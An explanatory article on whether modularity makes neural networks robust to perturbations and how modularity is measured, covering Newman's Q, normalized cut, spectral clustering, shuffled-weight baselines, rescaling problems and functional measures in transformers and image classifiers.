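# Does modularity make neural networks more robust to perturbations, and how is modularity measured?

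## What do modularity and robustness mean for a neural network?

A neural network is a program built from many simple calculating units joined by adjustable connections. It is modular when its units form groups, with strong interactions within each group and weak ones between groups. It is robust when it keeps performing after a disturbance. Engineers have long expected the two properties to go together, because a fault in one part of a modular machine need not spread to the rest. Whether they do in neural networks depends on the definition of a module and the type of disturbance.

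### Units, weights and training

Each unit holds a number, its activation. To compute it, the unit multiplies every activation it receives by the weight of the connection that carries it, sums the results, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function $f$:

$$a_i = f\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j + b_i\Big)$$

A common choice for $f$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A unit that receives activations of 0.5 and 1 through weights of 2 and −1, with a bias of 0.3, computes 1 − 1 + 0.3 and outputs 0.3. With a bias of −0.3, the sum would be −0.3 and the unit would output 0.

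The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) defines a feedforward network as one whose units are arranged in layers, with each layer taking input only from the layer before. The input layer holds the data, such as the brightness of each pixel, and the output layer holds the answer. The hidden layers in between detect patterns that nobody specifies in advance, as Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026) stress in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*. A recurrent network also feeds activations back into its own units at the next time step.

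Training sets the weights and biases. A program runs examples through the network, measures the error as a number called the loss, uses backpropagation to calculate how the loss would change with each weight, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The basic procedure doesn't favor modularity because the loss depends only on the network's answers. A modular network and a non-modular one have the same loss if their answers match.

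To look for modules, researchers usually turn the network into a graph. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) represents each unit as a node and each connection as an edge, with a strength equal to the absolute value of the connection's weight. This graph leaves out the biases, the signs of the weights, and the direction of the connections. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (Amer and Maul, 2019) describes leaving out direction as usual in the field. The graph shows which units can influence each other and how strongly, but it doesn't include the data or the activations.

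### A network of eight units

Suppose a small recurrent network with eight hidden units must name two handwritten digits. Units 1 to 4 all connect to one another, as do units 5 to 8, giving six connections in each group. One more connection joins units 4 and 5, so the network has 13 of the 28 possible connections. It has structural modularity because its graph divides naturally into these two groups.

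This network is also sparse, but sparsity is a separate property from modularity. If the same 13 connections were placed at random, on average five or six would fall inside the two groups and seven or eight would run between them. The network would be just as sparse, but it would no longer have an obvious cut. A network with all 28 connections is dense, but it is still modular if the 12 connections inside the groups are strong and the 16 between them are faint. Filan and colleagues separated the two properties by shuffling the weights within each layer of a trained network, which preserves its sparsity exactly, and checking whether the original divided more cleanly than the shuffled copies. Small convolutional networks (a standard design for images) whose weak weights had been pruned divided no more cleanly than their shuffled copies.

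The graph also doesn't show what the groups do. If the left digit goes only to units 1 to 4 and the right digit only to units 5 to 8, each group will probably learn to read its own digit. Silencing units 1 to 4 would then stop the network from reading the left digit but not the right, and silencing units 5 to 8 would do the reverse. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation and use it as their standard evidence for functional modularity, a division of labour between groups. But if both digits reach both groups, training may lead each group to do half of each job, leaving the network with the same 13 connections but no division of labour.

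Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built something close to this, a network with two recurrent modules of 25 units each. Each module received its own digit, and the correct output depended on whether the two digits were both odd or both even, so the modules needed to exchange only one bit of information. They varied the number of connections between the modules. Specialization stayed weak even when Newman's Q, the usual score of structural modularity, passed 0.4 in a design where it cannot exceed 0.5. At that point, only about one in nine of the possible connections between the modules was present. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), which used an earlier version with modules of 100 units, found that two of its three measures of specialization began to rise only when fewer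 than one in a hundred of these connections remained.

One likely reason is that signals in a recurrent network travel more than one step. A signal that enters a module through a few connections can spread through the whole module on the next step. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) states that structural modules become functional ones only if paths of several steps also stay within the module boundaries. Béna and Goodman's result shows that structural modularity does not guarantee functional modularity, but they used toy networks, so it cannot show how often the two differ in large models.

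Two tasks can also be separable in a network even when no grouping of its units reveals it. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks on eleven cognitive tasks and looked for a double dissociation between two of them. In networks whose units used a smooth S-shaped activation function, assigning units to tasks by their activity gave a dissociation score of 0.00, and searching for a better assignment raised it only to 0.08. When the researchers instead silenced directions, which are fixed weighted mixtures of all the units' activations, the score rose to 0.47. This was not far below the 0.59 reached by silencing groups of units in a network with a different activation function.

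Modules can be imposed by a designer or emerge during training. A designer imposes them by forbidding 15 of the 16 cross-connections before training starts. They emerge if the designer allows all 28 connections and training shrinks the cross-connections on its own. Some modularity does emerge this way. Filan and colleagues found that trained networks usually divide more cleanly than untrained ones, though their earlier paper, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), described the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

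Many large language models are divided into subnetworks by design. In these models, called mixtures of experts, a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many subnetworks, or experts. These experts are not necessarily functional modules, though. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, silenced six families of experts in a 218-billion-parameter model, each chosen for its apparent link to a language or skill. Only the Arabic family passed their strictest test, which required that silencing a family damage its own function while largely sparing the others.

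Modularity can also be partly designed and partly emergent. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) forced all the tokens of a document to share one pool of experts, but let the groupings of experts emerge during training. When they kept only the most relevant quarter of the experts, scores on subject tests fell by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 10 in a standard mixture of experts.

### Kinds of perturbation

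Five disturbances recur in the experiments, and each stands for something that happens to real networks.

- Removed or silenced units. The experimenter sets their activations to zero or to some neutral value. In a brain this corresponds to injury or stroke. In a computer it corresponds to a failed component, or to an engineer who deletes parts of a model to save memory.
- Changed weights. Computers store each weight as a string of bits, and radiation, voltage noise or ageing can flip them. An attacker can flip them too: *GPUHammer* (2025) reports bit flips, induced deliberately in the memory of a graphics processor, that cut the accuracy of models by up to 80%. Developers also change weights on purpose when they edit a model to correct a fact or remove a skill, and they want everything else to stay as it was.
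- Noisy activity. Random amounts added to the activations imitate the irregular firing of biological neurons, or electrical noise in low-power chips.
- Naturally corrupted inputs, such as blurred, foggy or badly compressed photographs. Nobody designed these to fool the network.
- Adversarial inputs, which somebody did design. The attacker calculates how the error would change with each pixel and shifts every pixel slightly in the harmful direction.

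A network that tolerates one perturbation on this list won't necessarily tolerate the others. In the eight-unit network with separate inputs, the gap between the groups means that losing units 1 to 4 affects only one digit. The gap doesn't help against fog over both pictures, because the fog affects both modules at once. Spare units that repeat each other's work would help if one of them failed, but not if an adversarial image caused the same error in all of them.

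### Robustness as a curve

A robustness experiment produces a curve of performance against the size of the perturbation, such as the number of units removed, the number of bits flipped or the strength of the noise. Suppose one network's accuracy falls from 95% with no perturbation to 60% under some perturbation, and another's falls from 80% to 65%. The second network loses less accuracy and ends higher, but the first is more accurate when the perturbation is mild. A claim that one network is more robust therefore needs to include the size of the perturbation and whether the comparison is of remaining performance or lost performance.

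How performance changes as damage increases also matters, because a model that looks robust in tests of limited damage can fail with slightly more. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, silenced combinations of four chosen units in a small Llama language model and measured its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among. Perplexity was 17.9 with no units silenced, below 19 with any one silenced, below 25 with any three silenced, and about 1.6 million with all four silenced.

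Hardware faults can also make performance drop suddenly, and the fault rate at which this happens depends on the task. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped random bits in the weights of language models at rates from one in a trillion to one in ten thousand. As the rate rose, wrong answers on competition mathematics went from faulty reasoning to stray languages and unfinished answers, and finally to gibberish. On programming problems, all the corrupted answers were gibberish once the rate passed one in a billion. For a model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each, that rate means about a hundred flipped bits. It is within the range that Wen and colleagues list for ordinary on-chip memory, whereas error-corrected memory in data centres has an error rate at least a hundred times lower.

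Ten units can be removed from a network in many ways, so an experimenter must also decide which removals the curve describes. Average-case robustness is the mean performance over all perturbations of a given size, and worst-case robustness is the performance under the most damaging one. The two measures can rank networks differently. Suppose network X has ten units and 90% accuracy. Losing any of nine units has no effect, but losing the tenth reduces accuracy to 10%. Network Y falls from 90% to 75% whichever unit it loses. X has the higher average accuracy after losing one random unit (82% versus 75%), but the lower accuracy after losing its most damaging unit (10% versus 75%).

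In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási found that which of two graphs is more robust can depend on how points are removed. The graphs had equal numbers of points and links, but one had a few heavily connected hubs and the other spread its links evenly. Removing 5% of the points at random increased the typical distance between points in the even graph but not in the graph with hubs. Removing the best-connected 5% doubled that distance in the graph with hubs and increased it in the even graph no more than random removal did. Those graphs performed no task, but trained networks can behave similarly. In three language models of about 70 billion parameters, Qin and colleagues found that silencing up to 1,000 random units raised perplexity gradually, while silencing between three and seven chosen units reduced the scores on seven benchmarks to zero.

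A single change to training can make a network more robust to one kind of input disturbance and less robust to another. In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) penalized image networks for having units that respond mainly to one class of object. Accuracy on naturally corrupted images, which they treat as the average case, rose from 13.5% to 17%, but resistance to adversarial images fell.

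The best measure depends on the threat. The average suits random faults, such as those caused by cosmic rays, and *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (2017) reports that worst-case guarantees against failing units are too strict for ordinary conditions. The worst case matters more when an attacker chooses the perturbation. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) propose a middle course, robustness to most perturbations rather than all.

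### Who asks, and why

Engineers want systems that survive faults and are easy to repair, and Amer and Maul list both properties among the attractions of modular design. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) adds that sparse links between modules contain the effects of local failures. Neuroscientists care about modularity and robustness partly because much of what they know about which brain region does what comes from injuries, and that inference is easiest when damage to one part leaves the others working normally.

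Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, have a further reason to study modularity. Filan and colleagues hope that if a network divides into parts, a person could understand each part separately and then combine the explanations. Members of a project that began in 2022 at the AI Safety Camp, a research programme for people entering the field, wanted to know when evolution or training selects for modular structure, in part because an agent's goals might occupy their own module. They sketched a plan to find the goal module while the system is still weak, freeze its weights, and let the rest grow more capable. They highly doubted the plan would work, but offered it to show why the groundwork matters.

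The plan would work only if the frozen part were separate in function as well as in wiring, because it would have to keep doing the same job while everything around it changed. The project's members were uneasy about judging modularity from connection strengths, since two strong connections can cancel each other out and have no combined influence.

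## How is modularity measured from a network's connections?

Structural modularity scores use only a network's weights, so researchers can compute them without running the network on data. To compute one, they turn the weights into a graph, search for a good division of the units into groups, score that division, and compare the score with that of a randomized network. The two usual scores are Newman's Q, from the study of social and biological networks, and the normalized cut, or n-cut, which Shi and Malik introduced in 2000 for dividing images into regions.

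### From weights to a graph

Take two layers of four units, with every unit in one layer connected to every unit in the other. The first two units of each layer form one block and the last two form another. Connections inside a block have weight 1, and connections between blocks have weight 0.1:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0.1 & 0.1\\ 1 & 1 & 0.1 & 0.1\\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 1 & 1\\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

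Each entry of the graph's adjacency matrix $A$ is the strength of the edge between two units, which is the absolute value of the weight connecting them. The entry is zero if the units aren't connected, as with two units in the same layer. A unit's degree $k_i$ is the sum of its edge strengths, which is 2.2 for every unit in this example. The graph's total edge weight $m$ is 8.8, with 8 inside the blocks and 0.8 between them.

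Convolutional networks need an extra step because their layers slide small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image, and each channel of a layer records where one pattern occurs. Filan and colleagues treat each channel as one node and set the strength of the edge between two channels to the sum of the absolute values in the kernel that links them. This sum discards the arrangement of the weights, so a kernel that detects vertical lines and one that blurs the picture can have edges of the same strength. They also leave out the input and the fully connected layers at the end of the network, so the score covers only part of the network.

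### Newman's Q

Q is the share of connection weight that falls inside modules, minus the share that would fall there by chance. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, compute it pair by pair over the units. Grouping the pairs by module gives the same number in a shorter form:

$$Q = \sum_{c}\left[\frac{m_c}{m} - \left(\frac{K_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

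Here $m_c$ is the weight inside module $c$, and $K_c$ is the total degree of the module's units. The squared term is the null model, which gives the share of weight expected inside the module if every unit kept its degree but the connections were random.

In the example, the blocks hold 8 of the 8.8 units of weight, a share of 0.91. Each block has half of the total degree, so we would expect a quarter of the weight to fall inside each by chance, for a total share of 0.5. Q is therefore 0.91 − 0.5, or about 0.41. If all 16 weights were equal, half the weight would lie inside the blocks, which is the share expected by chance, and Q would be 0.

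The subtraction is necessary because the inside share is highest when a single module contains the whole network, as *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) notes. The subtraction also limits Q to at most $1 - 1/k$ for $k$ modules of equal total degree, which is 0.5 for two modules and 0.9 for ten. A Q of 0.4 is therefore close to the maximum for a network with two modules but less than half the maximum for one with ten.

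### Normalized cut

The n-cut adds up, over the modules, the fraction of each module's connection weight that leads out of it:

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

$W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total weight of the connections between module $X_i$ and the rest of the network, and $\text{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of the degrees of the module's units. A lower n-cut means a more modular network. In the example, each block has a volume of 8.8 and its connections to the other block have a total weight of 0.8, so the n-cut is 0.8/8.8 + 0.8/8.8, or about 0.18. With all weights equal, it is 8/16 + 8/16 = 1.

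*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* notes in a footnote that its formula, the one above, differs from the standard definition by a factor of two. Versions that halve the sum would give 0.09 for the example. All the n-cuts below use the unhalved sum.

N-cut is easier to interpret when divided by the number of modules, $k$. If we pick a module at random, and then pick one of its units' connections with probability proportional to its weight, the result is the chance that this connection leaves the module. That chance is 9% in the example and 50% with equal weights.

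Q and n-cut are closely related. *Unifying equivalences across unsupervised learning, network science, and imaging/network neuroscience* (2025) summarizes a proof that minimizing n-cut is the same as maximizing a version of Q in which each module's contribution is divided by the module's total degree. For a fixed number of equally large modules, ordinary Q and n-cut therefore rank divisions identically, but they can rank them differently when the modules differ in size.

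### Searching for the division

The blocks in the example were already marked, but in a real network they are unknown. Researchers therefore search for the division with the highest score and use the best score they find as the network's score. Eight units can be split into two groups in 127 ways, but a thousand units can be split in far too many ways to check, so researchers use approximate methods.

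Spectral clustering, the usual shortcut for n-cut, starts from the normalized Laplacian, $L = I - D^{-1}A$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the degrees. Suppose each unit holds a number. Multiplying the list of numbers by $L$ replaces each unit's number with that number minus the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers. An eigenvector of $L$ is a list that this operation scales by a constant, called its eigenvalue. When the eigenvalue is small, the numbers differ little between strongly connected units.

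If every unit in the example holds 1, each matches its neighbours' average exactly, so the eigenvalue is 0. Every graph has this eigenvector. If the units of one block hold 1 and those of the other hold −1, the neighbours of a unit holding 1 average (2 − 0.2)/2.2, or 0.82. The difference, 0.18, is the second eigenvalue. The full list is 0, 0.18, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1.82, 2. Two eigenvalues are near zero and the other six are at least 1, because there are two ways to assign numbers so that nearly all strongly connected units match, one for each module. Removing the faint connections would reduce 0.18 to exactly 0. Making all the weights equal would give one 0, six 1s and a 2, which is the pattern of a monolithic network.

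The eigenvalue gap is the jump in the sorted eigenvalues, and the number of eigenvalues before it estimates the number of modules. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, use a layer-by-layer version to score networks trained with noisy units. They link units within each layer by the similarity of their incoming weights, then look for the largest gap. Their networks had to learn four unrelated functions of four inputs, so a modular solution should have four eigenvalues near 0 and a fifth near 1.

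Spectral clustering finds the modules by using each unit's entries in the $k$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues as its coordinates. In the example, one block's units are all at (1, 1) and the other's are all at (1, −1). A standard algorithm, k-means, then groups nearby points into clusters. The resulting division may not be the best one, because the method lets the coordinates take any value, whereas a unit either belongs to a module or doesn't. The eigenvalues limit how far off it can be, since no division into $k$ modules has an n-cut below the sum of the $k$ smallest eigenvalues. In the example, that sum is 0.18, which is also the n-cut of the two blocks, so no division into two modules has a lower one.

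To find a grouping with a high Q, most researchers use the Louvain algorithm, which moves units between groups, and then merges groups, as long as Q keeps rising. The algorithm also determines the number of modules, whereas in spectral clustering the researcher has to set that number, $k$.

### Trained networks against shuffled copies

Filan's group applied n-cut to trained image classifiers in two studies. In the 2020 study, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular*, they trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 units on small images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). They pruned 90% of each network's weights during further training, divided the network into four clusters, and compared its n-cut with those of 320 copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer.

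Untrained networks had an n-cut between 2.3 and 2.45, where lower means more modular. The pruned digit networks averaged 2.00 and the clothing networks 1.88, but their shuffled copies averaged 2.04 and 1.99, so most of the drop came from sparsity. The remaining difference was small but fairly consistent. Seven of the ten digit networks and all ten clothing networks had a lower n-cut than every one of their shuffled copies. Of the ten networks for animals and vehicles, only one did, and five were less modular than all their copies.

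Dropout, a training method that silences random units at each step, had a larger effect. It lowered the average n-cut to 1.84 for digits and 1.73 for clothing, and nine of the ten animal-and-vehicle networks now had a lower n-cut than all their copies. This increase in modularity is surprising, because one might expect the random silencing to make each unit spread its weights widely. But an n-cut of 1.73 with four clusters still means that 43% of a typical cluster's connection weight leads out of it, compared with about 60% before training. The figure was 9% in the eight-unit example, so the paper's description of its trained networks as rather monolithic fits the numbers.

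The 2021 study used 12 clusters and 50 shuffled copies, trained five networks per condition, and added convolutional networks. It also scored six large classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and compared each with 100 shuffled copies. The table shows some of the results from Filan and colleagues. VGG, ResNet and Inception are convolutional designs, and L1 is a training penalty on the sum of the absolute weights.

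| Network | n-cut | Mean of shuffled copies | Networks below every copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits, unpruned | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, digits, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| The same with dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| The same with L1 instead | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, pruned | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
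| The same with dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 7.80 | 8.21 | 1 of 1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4.13 | 4.19 | 1 of 1 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 2.91 | 2.94 | 0 of 1 (below 99 of 100) |

The ImageNet networks reliably have lower n-cuts than their shuffled copies, but only by 1% to 7%. Inception-V3 has by far the lowest n-cut, but its shuffled copies have n-cuts almost as low. Its modularity comes mainly from the parallel branches in its architecture, and training added very little.

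Filan and colleagues ran two more experiments to investigate where the extra modularity comes from. They first trained fully connected networks on 60,000 images of pure noise with random labels. The networks could not learn these labels, and after pruning they were no more modular than their copies (9.34 against 9.33). The researchers then used only 3,000 noise images, which the networks could memorize. All ten networks trained without dropout were more modular than their copies, averaging 8.75 against 9.15. The extra modularity therefore accompanied learning, even when that meant memorizing random labels, and was not a side effect of adjusting weights many times.

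The other experiment gave the networks a task with two separable parts. Each picture held two images side by side, and the answer depended on the sum of their classes. With digits, the pruned networks beat their copies by 0.72, compared with 0.11 when both halves showed the same class, so that reading one was enough. With clothing, the margins were 0.41 and 0.35, but the networks with the separable task had the higher n-cut. These results give only weak support to the idea that a separable task produces a modular network.

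Building in modularity before training was much easier. Filan and colleagues randomly assigned the hidden units to ten groups, then weakened the connections between groups and strengthened those within them. After ordinary training and pruning on digits, the n-cut was 5.75, compared with 8.88 without the grouping, and accuracy was 98.3%, compared with 98.4%. The same method had little effect on convolutional networks.

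According to a second-hand account from 2022, Filan said that the group had rerun its experiments with a different measure of modularity and found no more modularity than chance would produce. The account does not name the measure, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it. It is at least plausible, because most of the margins were small and they depend heavily on choices in the method. Filan still reports the original results in his 2024 dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, but notes that they cover only image classifiers and do not by themselves show that the clusters have any function.

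### Which null model?

The null model in Q's formula fits layered networks badly because it assumes that any two units could be connected, although units in the same layer, or in layers far apart, never are. For example, a network with six equally wide layers and all its weights equal has no modules in any useful sense, but its depth alone gives it a positive Q. Splitting it between the third and fourth layers leaves four of its five weight matrices intact, so the inside share is 0.8 and Q is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.30.

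Soligo and colleagues found the opposite error, with the same cause. They trained small networks to steer an agent around a grid, penalizing long connections, until separate strands for horizontal and vertical movement were visible by eye. The Louvain algorithm split these strands into pieces because a strand that runs through several layers lacks many of the connections that the null model predicts. It also grouped parts of different strands into one module because some inputs fed many units.

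Their alternative, isolation, uses no null model. It divides the weight inside each module by the total weight of all connections that touch that module, then averages over modules. The eight-unit example has an isolation of 0.83, or 0.33 with equal weights. Isolation is easy to interpret, but without a null model it cannot distinguish modularity from sparsity.

Shuffling weights within each layer, as Filan and colleagues did, is the better comparison because it preserves the layers, but it can also mislead. In the table, networks trained with the L1 penalty had an n-cut of 10.06 while their shuffled copies averaged 2.72, as if shuffling had created modules. This is probably because the penalty leaves a few strong weights among many that are almost zero. Scattering these weights at random would produce small, nearly isolated groups of units, which have a very low n-cut. Filan and colleagues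 saw something similar in some trained networks, whose n-cuts fell almost to zero because a few units had become disconnected from the rest. A very low n-cut therefore doesn't always indicate meaningful modules, and they reasonably retrained those networks until the score rose.

A stricter shuffle rearranges only the nonzero weights among themselves, so the pattern of connections stays fixed. Copies shuffled this way were more modular than fully shuffled copies but less modular than the trained networks. Both the pattern of connections left by pruning and the strengths of those connections therefore made the trained networks more modular.

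### How many clusters?

The earlier results held when Filan and colleagues asked for 4, 7, 10 or 12 clusters, but not when they asked for 2. With 2 clusters, none of 40 pruned networks had a lower n-cut than all its shuffled copies, and both trained and shuffled networks had n-cuts between 0.31 and 0.33. Depth probably explains this as well. If all weights are equal, slicing a network of this shape between its first and second hidden layers gives an n-cut of 0.34, close to the observed values. Shuffling weights within layers does not change that n-cut, so the comparison with shuffled copies is uninformative. The algorithm has to divide the layers themselves only when it must find more clusters.

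Methods that choose the number of clusters automatically bias the score upward. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) tries every number from 2 to 10, with five random restarts each, and keeps the division with the highest score. Picking the best of 45 attempts raises the score of any network, even a random one, so the score is meaningful only when compared with that of a randomized network put through the same search.

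A related setting, the resolution parameter $\gamma$, multiplies the chance term in Q, and raising it favours many small modules. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tried 16 values between 0.5 and 2 and kept the division with the highest Q. As described, this procedure favours the lowest value, because Q for any given division falls as $\gamma$ rises. At $\gamma = 0.5$, even a single module containing the whole network scores 0.5. They do, however, rerun the search on each randomized graph, which guards against mistaking a high Q that the search found by chance for real structure.

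### Signs and cancellation

Taking absolute values treats excitatory and inhibitory connections of the same size as equally strong. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* instead uses a signed score that also keeps each connection's direction. The score is the amount by which positive weight inside modules exceeds the amount expected by chance, minus the same quantity for negative weight. It is highest when neurons excite others in their own module and inhibit those in other modules.

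The absolute value seems the better choice for studying robustness. Silencing an inhibitory unit disturbs its targets just as silencing an excitatory one does, so inhibitory connections within a group also make its units depend on one another.

Neither version accounts for cancellation, the concern raised in the AI Safety Camp project. Suppose a unit in one module sends the same signal to two others, which pass it on to a unit in another module with weights of 1 and −1. The contributions cancel, so no signal arrives, but both scores count the connections separately. Detecting this requires following signals through the network, as the measures based on activity and ablation do.

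### The rescaling problem

A more basic difficulty is that networks with different weights can compute the same function. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ leaves the network's output unchanged, because the smaller outgoing weights cancel the change in the unit's activation. Each hidden unit can have its own $c$. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) states this symmetry formally for ReLU networks with any loop-free wiring.

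Rescaling a network's weights can change its modularity scores. For example, suppose a network has no biases and three layers of four units, with each layer split evenly between two blocks. Every input unit connects to every hidden unit with weight 1, while hidden units connect to output units with weight 1 only within their own block. Of the total weight of 24, 16 lies inside the blocks, so Q is 0.67 − 0.5, or 0.17, and the n-cut is 0.67. If every hidden unit's incoming weights are then multiplied by 0.1 and its outgoing weights by 10, the total weight between the input and hidden layers falls to 1.6, and the total between the hidden and output layers rises to 80. Q rises to 0.49, just below its two-block maximum of 0.5, and the n-cut drops to 0.02. The network still gives the same output for every input, and silencing any unit does the same damage as before.

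This matters most when someone trains a network to have a low n-cut, because training can then lower the score by rescaling alone. Filan and colleagues trained for a low n-cut by penalizing the second, third and fourth eigenvalues of the Laplacian. To keep rescaling from lowering the score, they returned every hidden unit to a fixed scale after each step, so that its incoming weights and bias had a Euclidean length of $\sqrt 2$.

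The penalty had mixed results. In pruned networks, it reduced the average n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51 and raised the share of networks with a lower n-cut than all their shuffled copies from four in ten to seven in ten. Accuracy on small digit images fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. In unpruned networks, the penalty reduced the average n-cut from 10.02 to 8.93, but the n-cut of the shuffled copies fell further, to 8.14, so the penalty had changed the distribution of the weights more than their arrangement.

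Fixing the length of the incoming weights gives equivalent networks equal scores. Both versions of the three-layer network then have a Q of 0.25. But the choice of length is a convention, and it changes Q. A length of 1 would give 0.33, and a length of 2 would give 0.17. Absolute scores from papers with different conventions are therefore not comparable, even for the same network.

Qian and colleagues also scale each unit's vector of incoming weights to a standard length before computing eigenvalues. This cancels any rescaling of the receiving unit, but not of the sending units, which changes the relative sizes of the incoming weights.

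### Scores for transformers

Filan's studies used networks that are small or old by current standards, and their method doesn't apply directly to language models. Most language models are transformers, whose components have no dedicated connections to one another. Each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, reads from and writes to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. One head can pass information to another by writing in directions that the other reads.

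Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, turns this into an edge strength. For a component with write matrix $W$ and a later one with read matrix $R$, the coupling is

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Dividing by the size of both matrices makes the coupling independent of their scale, which removes the rescaling problem at the level of single pairs, at the price of ignoring real differences in strength. It also has an exact chance level. If the directions were random, $C^2$ would average $1/d$, where $d$ is the width of the stream, 768 in the small version of GPT-2.

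Across seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, between 70% and 89% of head pairs were far from that level, some strongly coupled and others well below it. In GPT-2 small, the heads formed five communities with a Q of 0.283. Repeating the search with other random seeds gave values from 0.264 to 0.285, so the score is stable, but it is well below 0.8, the maximum for five equal modules. One community contained all five heads known to continue repeated sequences, although Wang used no information about what any head does.

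Li and colleagues compute a similar strength from the weights, without dividing by the matrices' sizes, for models as large as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. But they search for communities in a different graph, built from correlations between the heads' activity. The two graphs may differ, and they treat the degree of agreement as a separate finding. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) similarly reports Q for recurrent networks alongside separate scores for whether each group of units connects mainly to its own output and whether it responds mainly to its own input.

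## How is modularity measured from what the units do?

Functional measures require running the network. Researchers record its activations, silence parts of it, or search for the weights that one task needs, and check whether different groups of units perform different functions. The hard part is deciding what a unit's function is, because grouping units by the inputs they respond to can give different modules from grouping them by their effects on the output.

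### Grouping units that behave alike

In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording scored the similarity of every pair of units in a layer, used the scores as edge strengths in a graph, and searched for the grouping with the highest Q. An edge in this graph represents how similarly two units behave, whether or not they are connected in the network.

Upstream scores compare how two units respond to the input. The simplest is the absolute covariance of their activations, $h_i$ and $h_j$, over $K$ test images:

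$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{K-1}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(h_i(x_k)-\bar h_i\big)\big(h_j(x_k)-\bar h_j\big)\right|$$

Another upstream score compares the pixels to which each unit is most sensitive. Downstream scores compare the effects of the two units on the answer. One of them compares how each unit changes the network's ten outputs, and the other uses the second derivative of the loss $L$:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j}\right|$$

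This score is high when a change in one unit alters how much the other affects the loss. Each of the four scores also has a normalized version, so that a few highly variable units can't dominate the result.

Suppose two units both respond to a vertical stroke, but one raises the output for "1" and the other lowers the output for "8". An upstream score groups them because their activity is similar, while the score based on output changes separates them because they affect different outputs.

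Lange and colleagues trained 270 small networks to classify digits, using various strengths of dropout and of two penalties on large weights, and kept the 249 that reached 80% accuracy. To their surprise, dropout raised Q more than either penalty did, especially on the upstream scores. The number of modules barely changed, but the units within each module became near-copies of one another, perhaps because dropout silences units at random during training, so a network benefits from having a substitute for each one.

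Q alone can't distinguish redundancy, where many units are near-copies of each other, from a division of labour. Such a layer should survive the loss of a few units even if its modules don't do distinct jobs. Lange and colleagues suggest that redundancy may also explain why dropout made Filan and colleagues' weight graphs more modular.

The eight scores also grouped the units differently. Upstream scores gave similar groupings to one another, as did downstream scores, but the upstream and downstream groupings of the same layer had little in common. Training made them only slightly more alike, based on a comparison with 500 untrained networks. Much of the similarity among the downstream groupings was present before training, so it is little evidence of what the networks had learned.

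### Finding the weights that a task needs

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) look for modules made of weights. They argue against grouping units because several tasks can use the same unit just to carry signals, while using different weights to do the computation.

Researchers first train the network on the whole problem and freeze its weights. They then give every weight a probability of being kept, initially 0.9, and train these probabilities on one subtask, with a penalty that favours deleting weights. The weights whose final probability is above one half form the module for that subtask. The method either keeps a weight unchanged or deletes it, because a mask that could rescale weights might create a function that the network never had.

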